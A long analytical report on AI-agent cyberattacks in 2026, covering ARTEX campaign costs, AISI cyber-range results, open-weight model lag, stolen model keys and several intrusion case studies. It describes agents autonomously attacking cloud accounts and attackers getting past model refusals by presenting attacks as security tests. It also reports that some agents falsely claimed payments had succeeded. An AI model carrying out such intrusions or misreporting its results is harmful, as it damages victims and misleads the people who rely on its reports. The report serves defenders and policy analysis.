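The best figures come from the attackers' own records. The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX servers whose administrators had accidentally exposed the full database, including the agents' instructions and the attack history. Antipov (2026) describes three of the campaigns in *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*. Model companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so Check Point could estimate what the first two campaigns cost.

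| What the attacker wanted | Targets | Duration | Model bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 sellers | About two weeks | $700–1,500 | Over 300 stolen, 3 usable |
| Logins for a mobile game | 13 sites | 5 days | $180–360 | Over 190,000 found, about 6,000 working |
| Cryptocurrency | 292 targets | 4 days | No estimate | No money |

The bill works out to $70 to $150 per certificate seller and $14 to $28 per game site. The cryptocurrency campaign used 167.5 million tokens, compared with 36 billion in the certificate campaign. At the same price per token, it would have cost $3 to $7 in total, or one to two cents per target. An attempt that cheap is very unlikely to have been thorough, which may be one reason the campaign earned nothing.

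The cost of a useful result varied even more. Each usable certificate cost about $230 to $500, while a working game login cost three to six cents. A single "price of an AI attack" is therefore misleading, even for attackers using the same framework.

The $20 in the worked case is therefore a plausible bill for model use against an easy target. The true cost is higher because these figures leave out servers and the operator's time. The sample is also small and includes only operators who carelessly exposed their databases. Their targets sold certificates and game accounts, and may have been easier to enter than a bank's cloud account. Check Point had no comparable figures for human intruders attacking the same sites, so nobody knows even roughly how much cheaper AI made these attacks.

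Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) describes campaigns that often needed very little human involvement after the operator set the goal. In most of the recorded conversations, the operators were asking how the work was going. This is strong evidence that operators' working time has fallen, at least for these attacks.

While looking for a way into a cryptocurrency wallet that held about $600,000, agents found an unprotected interface that revealed keys to Amazon cloud storage. They used the keys to overwrite files at a service that distributes iPhone apps. The owners restored the original file, and Check Point saw no theft of funds. An agent that tries everything will find many such keys, whereas a human thief interested in the wallet might never have looked at that interface.

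### Customers who were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone call organisations with old systems, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organisations". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained staff in cybersecurity during the past year. Companies tend to increase security spending sharply after an attack. Their managers seem to have judged that an attack was unlikely or would do little damage, and Murphy and Stone think they were broadly right at the time that an attack was unlikely. This judgement was also easier to make because companies rarely pay for the harm a breach does to their customers.

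The survey covers businesses in general, and moving to the cloud solves some of their problems. But cloud customers must still fix most of the weaknesses that the NCSC found attackers using: credentials left in program code, faulty settings, default passwords, missing login checks and badly protected interfaces between programs. The agency warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

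For many customers, then, the fourth premise is probably true, though it is difficult to prove, because a company that has never suffered a breach may have had good defences, worthless data or luck. Johnson goes too far in writing that attackers now face "no meaningful financial or resource constraints" when they choose targets. At $70 to $150 per site, the certificate campaign would lose money on targets whose data earns less than that, and if the chance of success is low, the data must be worth many times more.

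The timing of the rise only partly supports the argument. The NCSC had forecast that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027. But on 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The rise that the NCSC later reported began that month. Capable models had been available for some time by then, so their low price may not have been enough to cause it. Attackers may also have needed a framework they could download instead of building their own.

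### Old weaknesses and "no new capability"

In the same November post, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools agents use "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker. This seems to count strongly against the claim that AI has made data more vulnerable. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, likewise found no zero-days or frontier models in the ARTEX campaigns up to October. In the South Korean bank breaches, the attackers found services that returned private information, substituted one customer's identifier for another's and repeated the request in bulk, all of which people have done by hand for years.

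However, the cost argument does not depend on a new method. In the worked case, the chance of success stayed at 2%, and the attack became profitable only because it became cheaper. The NCSC's sentence also concerns only the scanners and other security tools that an agent operates. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the same post credits the frameworks themselves with "an uplift in capability". An agent can make an old scanner more dangerous by running it all night and acting on every result.

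The objection shows that familiar defences still work. The NCSC believes that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so a customer who removes old keys and requires a second factor benefits as much as before, and probably more. But these defences may not remain sufficient. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), published on 1 December, warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The November post described what attackers were doing with cheap models, and its reassurance about old weaknesses may not hold for stronger models.

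### Turning stolen data into money

Breaking in may no longer be the hardest part of making money from an attack. Only about 1% of the stolen certificates worked, and the operator of the cryptocurrency campaign ended up with an empty wallet. Some models wrongly reported successful transfers because they treated a website's reply as a completed payment. Thieves whose agents collect huge amounts of data still have to find out which of it is genuine, then use it or find a buyer. If that work takes skilled people, a shortage of them still limits the number of profitable attacks, but at a later stage than before.

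A glut of similar stolen records would make this worse for thieves, because the price should fall and so would the value in the break-even rule. In the worked case, the attack becomes unprofitable if the data's value falls by more than 80%, to below $1,000. Stolen game logins or card numbers could plausibly lose that much value, because one seller's records are much like another's.

In extortion, the victim is the buyer, and thefts from other companies do not directly reduce what it would pay to keep its own files private. Those thefts might make companies less willing to pay at all, though, and the share of GuidePoint's clients who paid had already fallen to about a fifth. Spies do not need a buyer for what they steal. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.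 Lower costs let a group such as Vapor Panda, which wants the files of foreign ministries, target more ministries.

The difficulty of making money therefore weakens the argument most for bulk theft of ordinary records and hardly at all for espionage. Victims can still be harmed when the thief makes no money. A thief who fails to sell a medical database has still read it and may publish it, and someone who expects a profit will attack even if none comes.

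### Noise and the risk of arrest

When an AI agent searches exhaustively, it leaves traces. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes intrusions that Google investigated. In one, an agent produced 240 log entries while trying to take control of a server through its database. Another agent used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 of the victim's staff. The NCSC considers such attacks easy to detect. If defenders stop more of them, the chance of success falls, and if the police catch more attackers, the cost of attacking rises.

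Detection helps only if somebody responds in time. Google saw one attacker go from capturing a first account to gaining deep access in about four hours, and another do so in 15 minutes. Amazon executives said that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). The organisations Murphy and Stone discuss are also the least likely to have anyone reading the logs at night.

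AI could make arrests more or less likely. Investigators often identify intruders by personal habits, such as the way they write an attack or the malicious software they reuse. Thousands of operators sharing one framework leave fewer such clues, and analysts told Johnson that more hackers now build new software for each attack. But Check Point and CrowdStrike both found that careless operators leave complete transcripts on open servers. In the worked case, the expected cost of arrest would have to rise from $10 to more than $90 per attempt before the attack became unprofitable. Such an increase seems unlikely because many operators live in countries that will not extradite them.

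Defenders have a better prospect of lowering the attacker's chance of success. If an attack costs $20 and the data is worth $5,000, the attack loses money once that chance drops from 2% to below 0.4%, a fall of four fifths. Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud accounts, measured a proportional reduction of about that size. In its test, agents running a version of ARTEX had limited access to a copy of an Amazon cloud environment. Without decoys, they reached a goal, such as protected data or wider permissions, in 58 of 60 runs. With decoys and misleading documents, they did so in 11 of 59, and all 59 runs set off at least one alarm.

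Attackers also pay for wasted effort. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that such traps made each successful attack 23 times as expensive. That figure comes from Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, which divides the total model bill, including failed runs, by the number of goals reached. The tests lasted at most two hours and used traps of Tracebit's own design, and attackers who learn about them will adapt. The NCSC expects that future attack frameworks may put stealth first, which would make them harder to detect but would also sacrifice some of the speed and exhaustive search that make them cheap.

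## Which attackers can obtain capable models, and how soon

The ARTEX attacks of autumn 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses and did not need frontier models. But in tests, the best models can now break into networks that lack such obvious weaknesses. So the danger to stored data depends partly on who can use these models and how long defenders have before everyone can use them.

### Break-ins on practice networks

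A cyber range is a practice network built to be broken into. It has machines, user accounts and security software like a real company's, but no real data. Testers once relied on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the attacker has to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises these puzzles as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring.

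The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on its own simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. Completing it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. But the network was undefended, its designers had planted the weaknesses, and the attacker started inside it.

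AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that this range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate groups of Windows machines for office work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The AI agent started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told the agent to take control of the research machines and gave it no other instructions.

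| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this network, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak.

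The absence of a planted flaw matters because models find planted flaws much more easily. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen, a US consultancy, tested nine models. All nine scored near the maximum against a flaw the testers had planted, but none found a real flaw they had not seen before. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models had to form theories about how the defences worked, design experiments and build their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

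The test was also easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and the machines lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router let the agent reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of its ability to get in from the internet.

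Most importantly, no person or AI system investigated alarms or shut the intruder out, although the security software could block some actions automatically. An exercise by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in which human specialists attacked real organisations with permission, shows how much active defenders can matter. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that one organisation's defenders isolated all three captured machines within 20 minutes, which forced the attackers to abandon their plan. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours. However, when the CISA exercise resumed on the assumption that the attackers were already inside, the attackers found other routes through faulty permissions and cloud settings.

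The newest models don't seem to be much better at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An organisation whose staff watch the logs and respond quickly is probably much better protected than Zero Energy was, although nobody has published a run of the range with live defenders.

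### Tests in cloud accounts

Zero Energy is a poor simulation of a cloud customer because all of its machines are on the company's own premises. AISI acknowledges that most organisations rely on cloud services to check their users' identities. To succeed in Zero Energy, an agent has to move between Windows machines and defeat the protections on each. In a cloud account, an attacker who has a credential with wide permissions can access the storage directly and may never touch an individual machine. The models' persistence and ability to learn from failed attempts should carry over to the cloud, but much of their work on Windows would be irrelevant there.

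In one test on a real cloud environment, AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of its research platform, the version where engineers try out changes. AISI found and fixed several real problems, including a five-step path to other users' data, for under £150. Its engineers and security staff took part, so the test doesn't show what an agent can do alone.

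SecurityBuzz's *What Zealot Reveals About AI's Cloud Offensive Capabilities* describes an AI system built to demonstrate attacks on cloud accounts. The system exploited a combination of well-known mistakes rather than new flaws. These included roles with too many permissions and an exposed service for issuing keys, the kind of service the Capital One thief used. Tracebit's test gives similar evidence, since its agents almost always reached a goal when the environment had no decoys.

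These results suggest that a badly configured cloud account is an easier target for an agent than Zero Energy, and that breaking into one doesn't require the newest model. A well-configured account is harder to judge because it may have no machines for the agent to attack, and none of these tests measured how often a frontier model can break into such an account while someone is defending it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

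An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented machines doesn't need an account with the model's developer, and the model's refusals may offer little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Such attackers have to wait until somebody publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

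In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was about as capable at hacking as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate uses the group's Cyber ECI, an index that combines the results of different security tests on one scale. The index draws on about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether models can build working attacks on software flaws (Ho, 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*). The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4, a March model that scored 157, and GPT-5.5, an April model that scored 162. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

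A comparison of general ability gives a much shorter delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grew daily after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

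The date of measurement explains part of the difference. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later. If Z.ai kept to that plan, the model had been out for about seven weeks when Epoch measured the gap, and the gap would have been closer to five months at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet available. Another difference is that Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, while Epoch's index includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially restricted to selected organisations.

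How far open-weight models trail closed ones also depends on the type of task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On short security tasks, it did about as well as a model from February 2026, but on The Last Ones, a long simulated attack, it got only as far as one from November 2025. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 matched comparable closed models on limited tasks but solved none of the long attack scenarios, some of which those models could complete.

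Published tests can also make a model look better than it is, because its developer may have trained it on the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reports that Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

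A further estimate comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Source | What the tests measure | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on practice networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Combined security tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
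| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | Several | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

For cloud intrusions, four to seven months is a better estimate of the delay than three, because an intrusion requires security skills and usually many steps. Attack frameworks may shorten the delay by doing some of the planning. Booz Allen found that adding attack software narrowed the differences between models, and anyone who copies ARTEX can already get such help.

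GPT-6 Astra was available by October 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, one with similar hacking ability should appear in about April or May 2027. If the gap is three months, it would appear in January. Both dates are uncertain. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. In general ability, the gap may have grown slightly, from an average of about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

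Price will not delay attackers much. At the developers' advertised prices, a run on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek's model did not get as far into the network, but an attacker can afford many failed runs at that price.

### Stolen keys, resold access and misused accounts

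Attackers can also use closed models before any open-weight model catches up, for example by stealing a key from a paying customer. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) describes a case that the cloud security company Wiz investigated, in which thieves took a company's key from one of the AI developer platforms that intruders broke into that autumn. The key gave access to Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from many developers.

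Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested the key with a single request. For the next four days the thieves made only a few requests with it, apparently to check that it still worked. They then tried models from many developers and began using the key in bulk. In 30 hours they made about 800,000 requests, or more than seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. The requests stopped when the key was disabled.

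About 22% of the successful calls, roughly 160,000, went to Claude Opus 5.5, which was level with GPT-6 Astra at the top of Epoch's security index in its October figures. A thief with this key did not have to wait six months for a model this capable. However, the key did not work for Claude Fable 5.1. Limiting which models a key can access therefore reduces what a thief gains, just as narrow permissions protect stored files.

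The calls may not have been used for hacking. Brokers resell stolen access, which Read and McCarthy think encourages more theft by giving thieves an easy way to make money. Some buyers may only want cheap AI, while others may want to train a competing model on the answers. US companies have accused Chinese AI labs of this practice, called distillation. If they are right, stolen access could also help open-weight models catch up faster.

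A stolen key gives access to a model with its safeguards still on, which makes it less useful for hacking than the models in AISI's test. The victim may also notice the bill and cancel the key, as eventually happened here. Resold access is cheap and hides the buyer from the AI company, but the buyer can lose it without warning mid-intrusion. An attacker who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and can't be cut off, so a patient attacker may prefer one even though it is less capable.

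Attackers can also open their own accounts and misuse them. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses a campaign in which a group that Anthropic believes is backed by the Chinese state used the company's model to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. It was the first publicly known case of its kind. Supervision did not prevent the campaign, but it allowed Anthropic to discover and describe it.

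Safeguards have improved since then. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to get around their limits on hacking help, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An intrusion may need hundreds of separate requests, so even a few refusals can interrupt it and draw attention to the account. But an attacker needs a frontier model for only some of the work and can use a model that never refuses for the rest.

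State-backed groups and well-funded criminals are best placed to obtain capable models, since they can buy or steal new access when a company closes their accounts. A state might also obtain unreleased models from developers in its own country. Attackers with little money or skill are more likely to depend on open-weight models and access bought from brokers.

### Whether restricting frontier models buys time

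The argument for restricting a dangerous model is that it gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with the model before attackers have anything as good. AISI calls this "preparation time". It is useful if most attackers lack access, and if defenders can both find the weaknesses with the restricted model and repair them before that time runs out.

AISI's test of its own cloud platform is evidence that the second condition holds, because frontier models helped its staff find and fix real routes to users' data within two weeks. The third condition is harder to satisfy, because each customer has to correct its own roles and keys. AISI had engineers and security specialists to do this, but many small cloud customers have neither, so they would gain little from early access even if a developer offered it.

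The first condition is only partly true, as the stolen keys show. But open-weight models have not caught up with the best closed models. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2, released in June, level with closed models from before the April jump, and by mid-October no open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's score of 165 on Epoch's index. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already closed the gap, so governments could no longer keep strong hacking abilities out of attackers' hands.

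A stronger objection is that restricting Mythos Preview made little difference. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April. He considered GLM-5.3 equally dangerous, yet more than a month after its release there was little public sign of harm. By 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins, he still largely held this view but was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

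The release of GLM-5.3 doesn't settle the question, though. The model scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, and its weights came out more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders had spent those months repairing software, some of them with Mythos Preview. A quiet September could therefore mean that the delay had worked. The NCSC also dates a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, which weakens the claim that little changed. But GLM-5.3 may not have caused the rise, because weaker and cheaper models could already run ARTEX.

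Keeping GPT-6.2 Astra away from criminals doesn't protect cloud customers from cheap attacks that older models can carry out, such as finding a forgotten access key. Restricting the model is most useful to organisations that have already dealt with such weaknesses, because it gives them several months to prepare for attacks on flaws that only the strongest models can discover.

Developers already release some models in stages, but the stages are short. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public 13 days later. Z.ai planned a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen its safeguards. Google can still monitor its model and close accounts after release, but Z.ai cannot take back the weights once people have copied them. A ban on publishing weights in one country would have limited effect while the leading open-weight models come from another. Mozilla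 reports that the US government considered a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

OpenAI treats a model as a "Critical" risk if it can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy later tested a very similar ability in simulation, and the model succeeded. OpenAI nevertheless released it with monitoring and stricter refusals, which limit what users can do with the model more than they delay access to it.

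A large software company may be able to fix an urgent flaw in two weeks, but its customers still have to install the fix. They may have little time to do so. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

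## AI-run intrusions into customers' cloud accounts

By autumn 2026, AI agents were attacking real companies' cloud accounts as well as practice networks, and defenders had published several reports of the attacks. In most of these cases, the agents got in with stolen credentials or through faulty settings, and a single operator could attack many customers at once.

### ARTEX and its users

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that malicious use of the ARTEX framework had begun by August 2026, the month after its release. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but it still circulates in modified copies, archived versions and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO.

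Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' ARTEX servers that investigators have examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, their low price and their lack of visible safeguards when an operator presents the attack as a security test.

ARTEX has hundreds of modified copies, and in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, a report from Wiz, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) warn against treating everything done with them as one campaign. The users known so far have little in common. They include Vapor Panda, the espionage group that attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and Storm-0940, another group linked to the Chinese state, which used ARTEX in attempts to reach further victims through software suppliers. Criminals also used it to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Investigators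 need other evidence to connect two intrusions that involve ARTEX, because its use shows only that the attackers downloaded the same software.

How much the operator does also varies. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that VAPOR PANDA combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. In *ARTEX at Scale*, a summary of CrowdStrike's findings, Trent (2026) writes that a person directed a hierarchy of agents. The agents shared what they learned, changed route when blocked and avoided machines running security software. In one intrusion, planning alone took about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost roughly $30 to $60 at the price per token in the certificate campaign that Check Point studied.

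Other frameworks work in a similar way. McCarthy and Ramati name Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike, and have also seen attackers use general-purpose agent software. Google's reports show how quickly the practice spread. In September 2026, the company wrote that the most advanced attackers were beginning to hand work to agents. By 30 October, its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was telling customers how to deal with highly automated intrusions. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, said in its title that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

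### One attacker and 72 hours

*Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an early case in which a person working alone used AI agents to attack an Amazon cloud customer. The Israeli security company Sygnia reported the attack in July. The attacker, who wanted to extort money, obtained an access key through weaknesses in an internet-facing application.

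With that key, the attacker used AI to do four jobs at the same time. The AI searched for more passwords and keys, some of which the customer had stored as readable text. It created new users and keys and altered the files that install the company's software, so that the attacker could get back in. It copied the customer's databases. It also blocked access to stored files and shut down running services, to show the company what the attacker could do.

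All this took 72 hours. Sygnia estimates that it would have taken weeks without AI, though it had no matching attack by an unaided person for comparison. According to Mandiant, the median intrusion in the Americas in 2025 went unnoticed for 12 days, four times as long. An extortionist eventually has to reveal the attack, but this attacker had probably taken the data before a typical company would have noticed the intrusion.

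Sygnia blames poor monitoring and gaps in how the customer stored secrets, managed accounts, set permissions and controlled software installation. The attacker used no zero-day or new kind of malware. Running the jobs in parallel made the ordinary methods harder to counter, because cancelling the first key would have done little once the attacker had created others.

It is less clear how much the AI acted without human direction. Sygnia describes the work as "AI-assisted or agentic", which could mean that agents ran unattended for hours or that a person checked each step. The case is good evidence that one attacker can now do what used to need more time or more people, but weaker evidence that the attacker needed little skill.

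### Eight identities and 56 requests

Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs another intrusion into Amazon cloud accounts, this one run with CyberStrikeAI. Elastic, which sells search and security software, worked from Amazon's log of requests to a customer's account. The intruder used eight identities (users or roles) in four accounts over 16 days.

The burst in the title was one request every 2.5 milliseconds, or about 400 a second. No person can work at that speed, but a simple script can, so the burst proves that the requests were automated but not that AI was involved. The framework is better evidence of AI. The FBI describes ARTEX checking in under a second what a stolen credential allows its holder to do. If the burst in Elastic's case had the same purpose, the intruder could have known what access was available before any alert reached a person.

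Yet the whole intrusion lasted 16 days, which is longer than Mandiant's median. Nobody can interrupt a burst of 141 milliseconds, but a customer that reads its logs has many chances to interrupt an intrusion over 16 days. Elastic wrote two detection rules from the log, so the log already contained the information needed to recognise such an attack. Removing the intruder is harder, because a security team that finds one misused identity and cancels its keys still has seven more to find, possibly in accounts that other teams run.

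### The ARTEX-Harvester campaign

Between late October and mid-November 2026, Wiz followed a campaign it named ARTEX-Harvester, one of about a dozen it was tracking. McCarthy and Ramati link the campaign, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. Part of their evidence is that the framework numbered its tasks, and the numbers continued upwards from one victim to the next. This is a good reason to think a single operator was responsible.

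Many of the attempts failed, so activity doesn't mean a breach. The operator simultaneously tried stolen credentials, storage that might be open to anyone, sign-up and password-reset pages, and login services at many organisations. Almost every request came through a different home or office internet connection. The campaign used more than 220 IP addresses against one target, which makes blocking addresses nearly useless.

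In one successful intrusion, the operator started with stolen credentials for the customer's code repository. Companies commonly give the automated system that builds and tests each code change access to their cloud accounts so that it can deploy the result. The operator exploited this access to get from the repository into the cloud, then copied the private code and the passwords and keys that the build system could read.

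At the same time, the operator used a stolen token belonging to one of the customer's applications. The token's account had far wider permissions than an application normally needs, which gave the operator control of all the machines that ran the customer's applications. Once the operator had the first credentials, neither route depended on a software flaw, and both worked because the credentials allowed too much.

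The framework carried out and numbered the tasks, while a person had presumably chosen the targets and supplied at least some of the stolen credentials. The framework also put words such as "pentest" in the names of the things it created. Wiz reports that its ordinary detection rules, which don't look for AI, flagged the activity as well. Wiz sells those rules as part of a product, but the claim is plausible because an unexpected program with full control of a machine is suspicious whoever creates it. Labels like "pentest" will be less useful in future because an operator can remove them.

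### The attack on Perplexity

Perplexity, a US company best known for its AI search engine, stopped an attacker that reportedly breached two other companies. The attacker wanted credentials for Amazon Bedrock, which thieves had used to reach frontier models in the earlier stolen-key case that Wiz investigated. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the attacker sought access to two of the newest models.

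The operator created the first throwaway accounts between 24 and 28 October 2026 and probed quietly for several days. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the agent then sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes on 2 November, and about 22,000 more in two 15-minute bursts the next day. It also guessed at the names of more than 3,300 files in Perplexity's cloud storage over 14 hours, but did not open any private ones.

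In some of the requests, the agent tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch credentials from their cloud's internal key service, much as the Capital One thief had done in 2019. Perplexity's software checks the actual destination of such a request when it connects, and blocked every attempt. Other checks stopped the agent from reading other users' data or giving itself more permissions.

Perplexity also limits how many requests each account can make, but this worked less well than its other checks. Whenever an account reached its limit, the agent opened another. It used more than 40 accounts and about 290 internet addresses, so no single account showed the full extent of the attack. Opening more accounts didn't get the agent past those other checks, because none of the accounts had permission to see anything private.

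During the attack, Perplexity's staff found the attacker's server, where more than 10,000 files were open to anyone. The files showed that the attacker was using Cairn, which records what its agents discover as "facts" and hands out new tasks as "intents". Each discovery can lead to further tasks without instructions from the operator. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 tasks in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at a time. The agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but later tasks returned to 19 of them and tried something new.

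The files also identified two other victims, which Perplexity warned but did not name. At one, the agent found a customer's login token in the company's code history. Somebody had deleted the token from the code, but it still worked because nobody had cancelled it. The agent used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace. The Hacker News reports that the attacker obtained cloud credentials at both companies.

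This is the best documented of the four cases, because the agent's own records include what it tried and which tasks it set itself. It also allows a rough comparison, since the same operator used the same framework against different defences. However, the two companies have not given their own accounts, and the server may have held traces of victims that Perplexity could not identify. Perplexity credits its own agent product with noticing the attack, a claim in which it has a commercial interest because it sells agents. But ordinary checks kept the attacker out, and they would have worked just as well against a person.

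### Harvesting credentials in bulk

Many of these intrusions began with a stolen or exposed credential, and other campaigns use AI agents to collect such credentials in bulk. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes one such campaign by a financially motivated group, which Google reported in September.

The group built its own framework, so it didn't need ARTEX. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the group first broke into one organisation's cloud, then built the framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents followed prepared playbooks to scan for credentials and collect them. They fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. The attack traffic came from the first victim's cloud, so to the other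 organisations it would have looked like it came from a legitimate company.

In a second campaign, attackers gathered over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days, an average of more than one server a minute.

Such totals overstate the immediate danger. In the game-login campaign that Check Point studied, only about 3% of the logins worked. Bulk theft also predates AI agents, as when infostealers collected passwords from Snowflake's customers. But agents can carry on when a server differs from what the attacker expected, whereas a simple script would fail until somebody repaired it.

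John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Harvesting credentials fits that description, since attackers can finish before most companies have read the first alert. A working credential may cause harm only months later, after a broker has sold it.

### Old weaknesses and a new flaw

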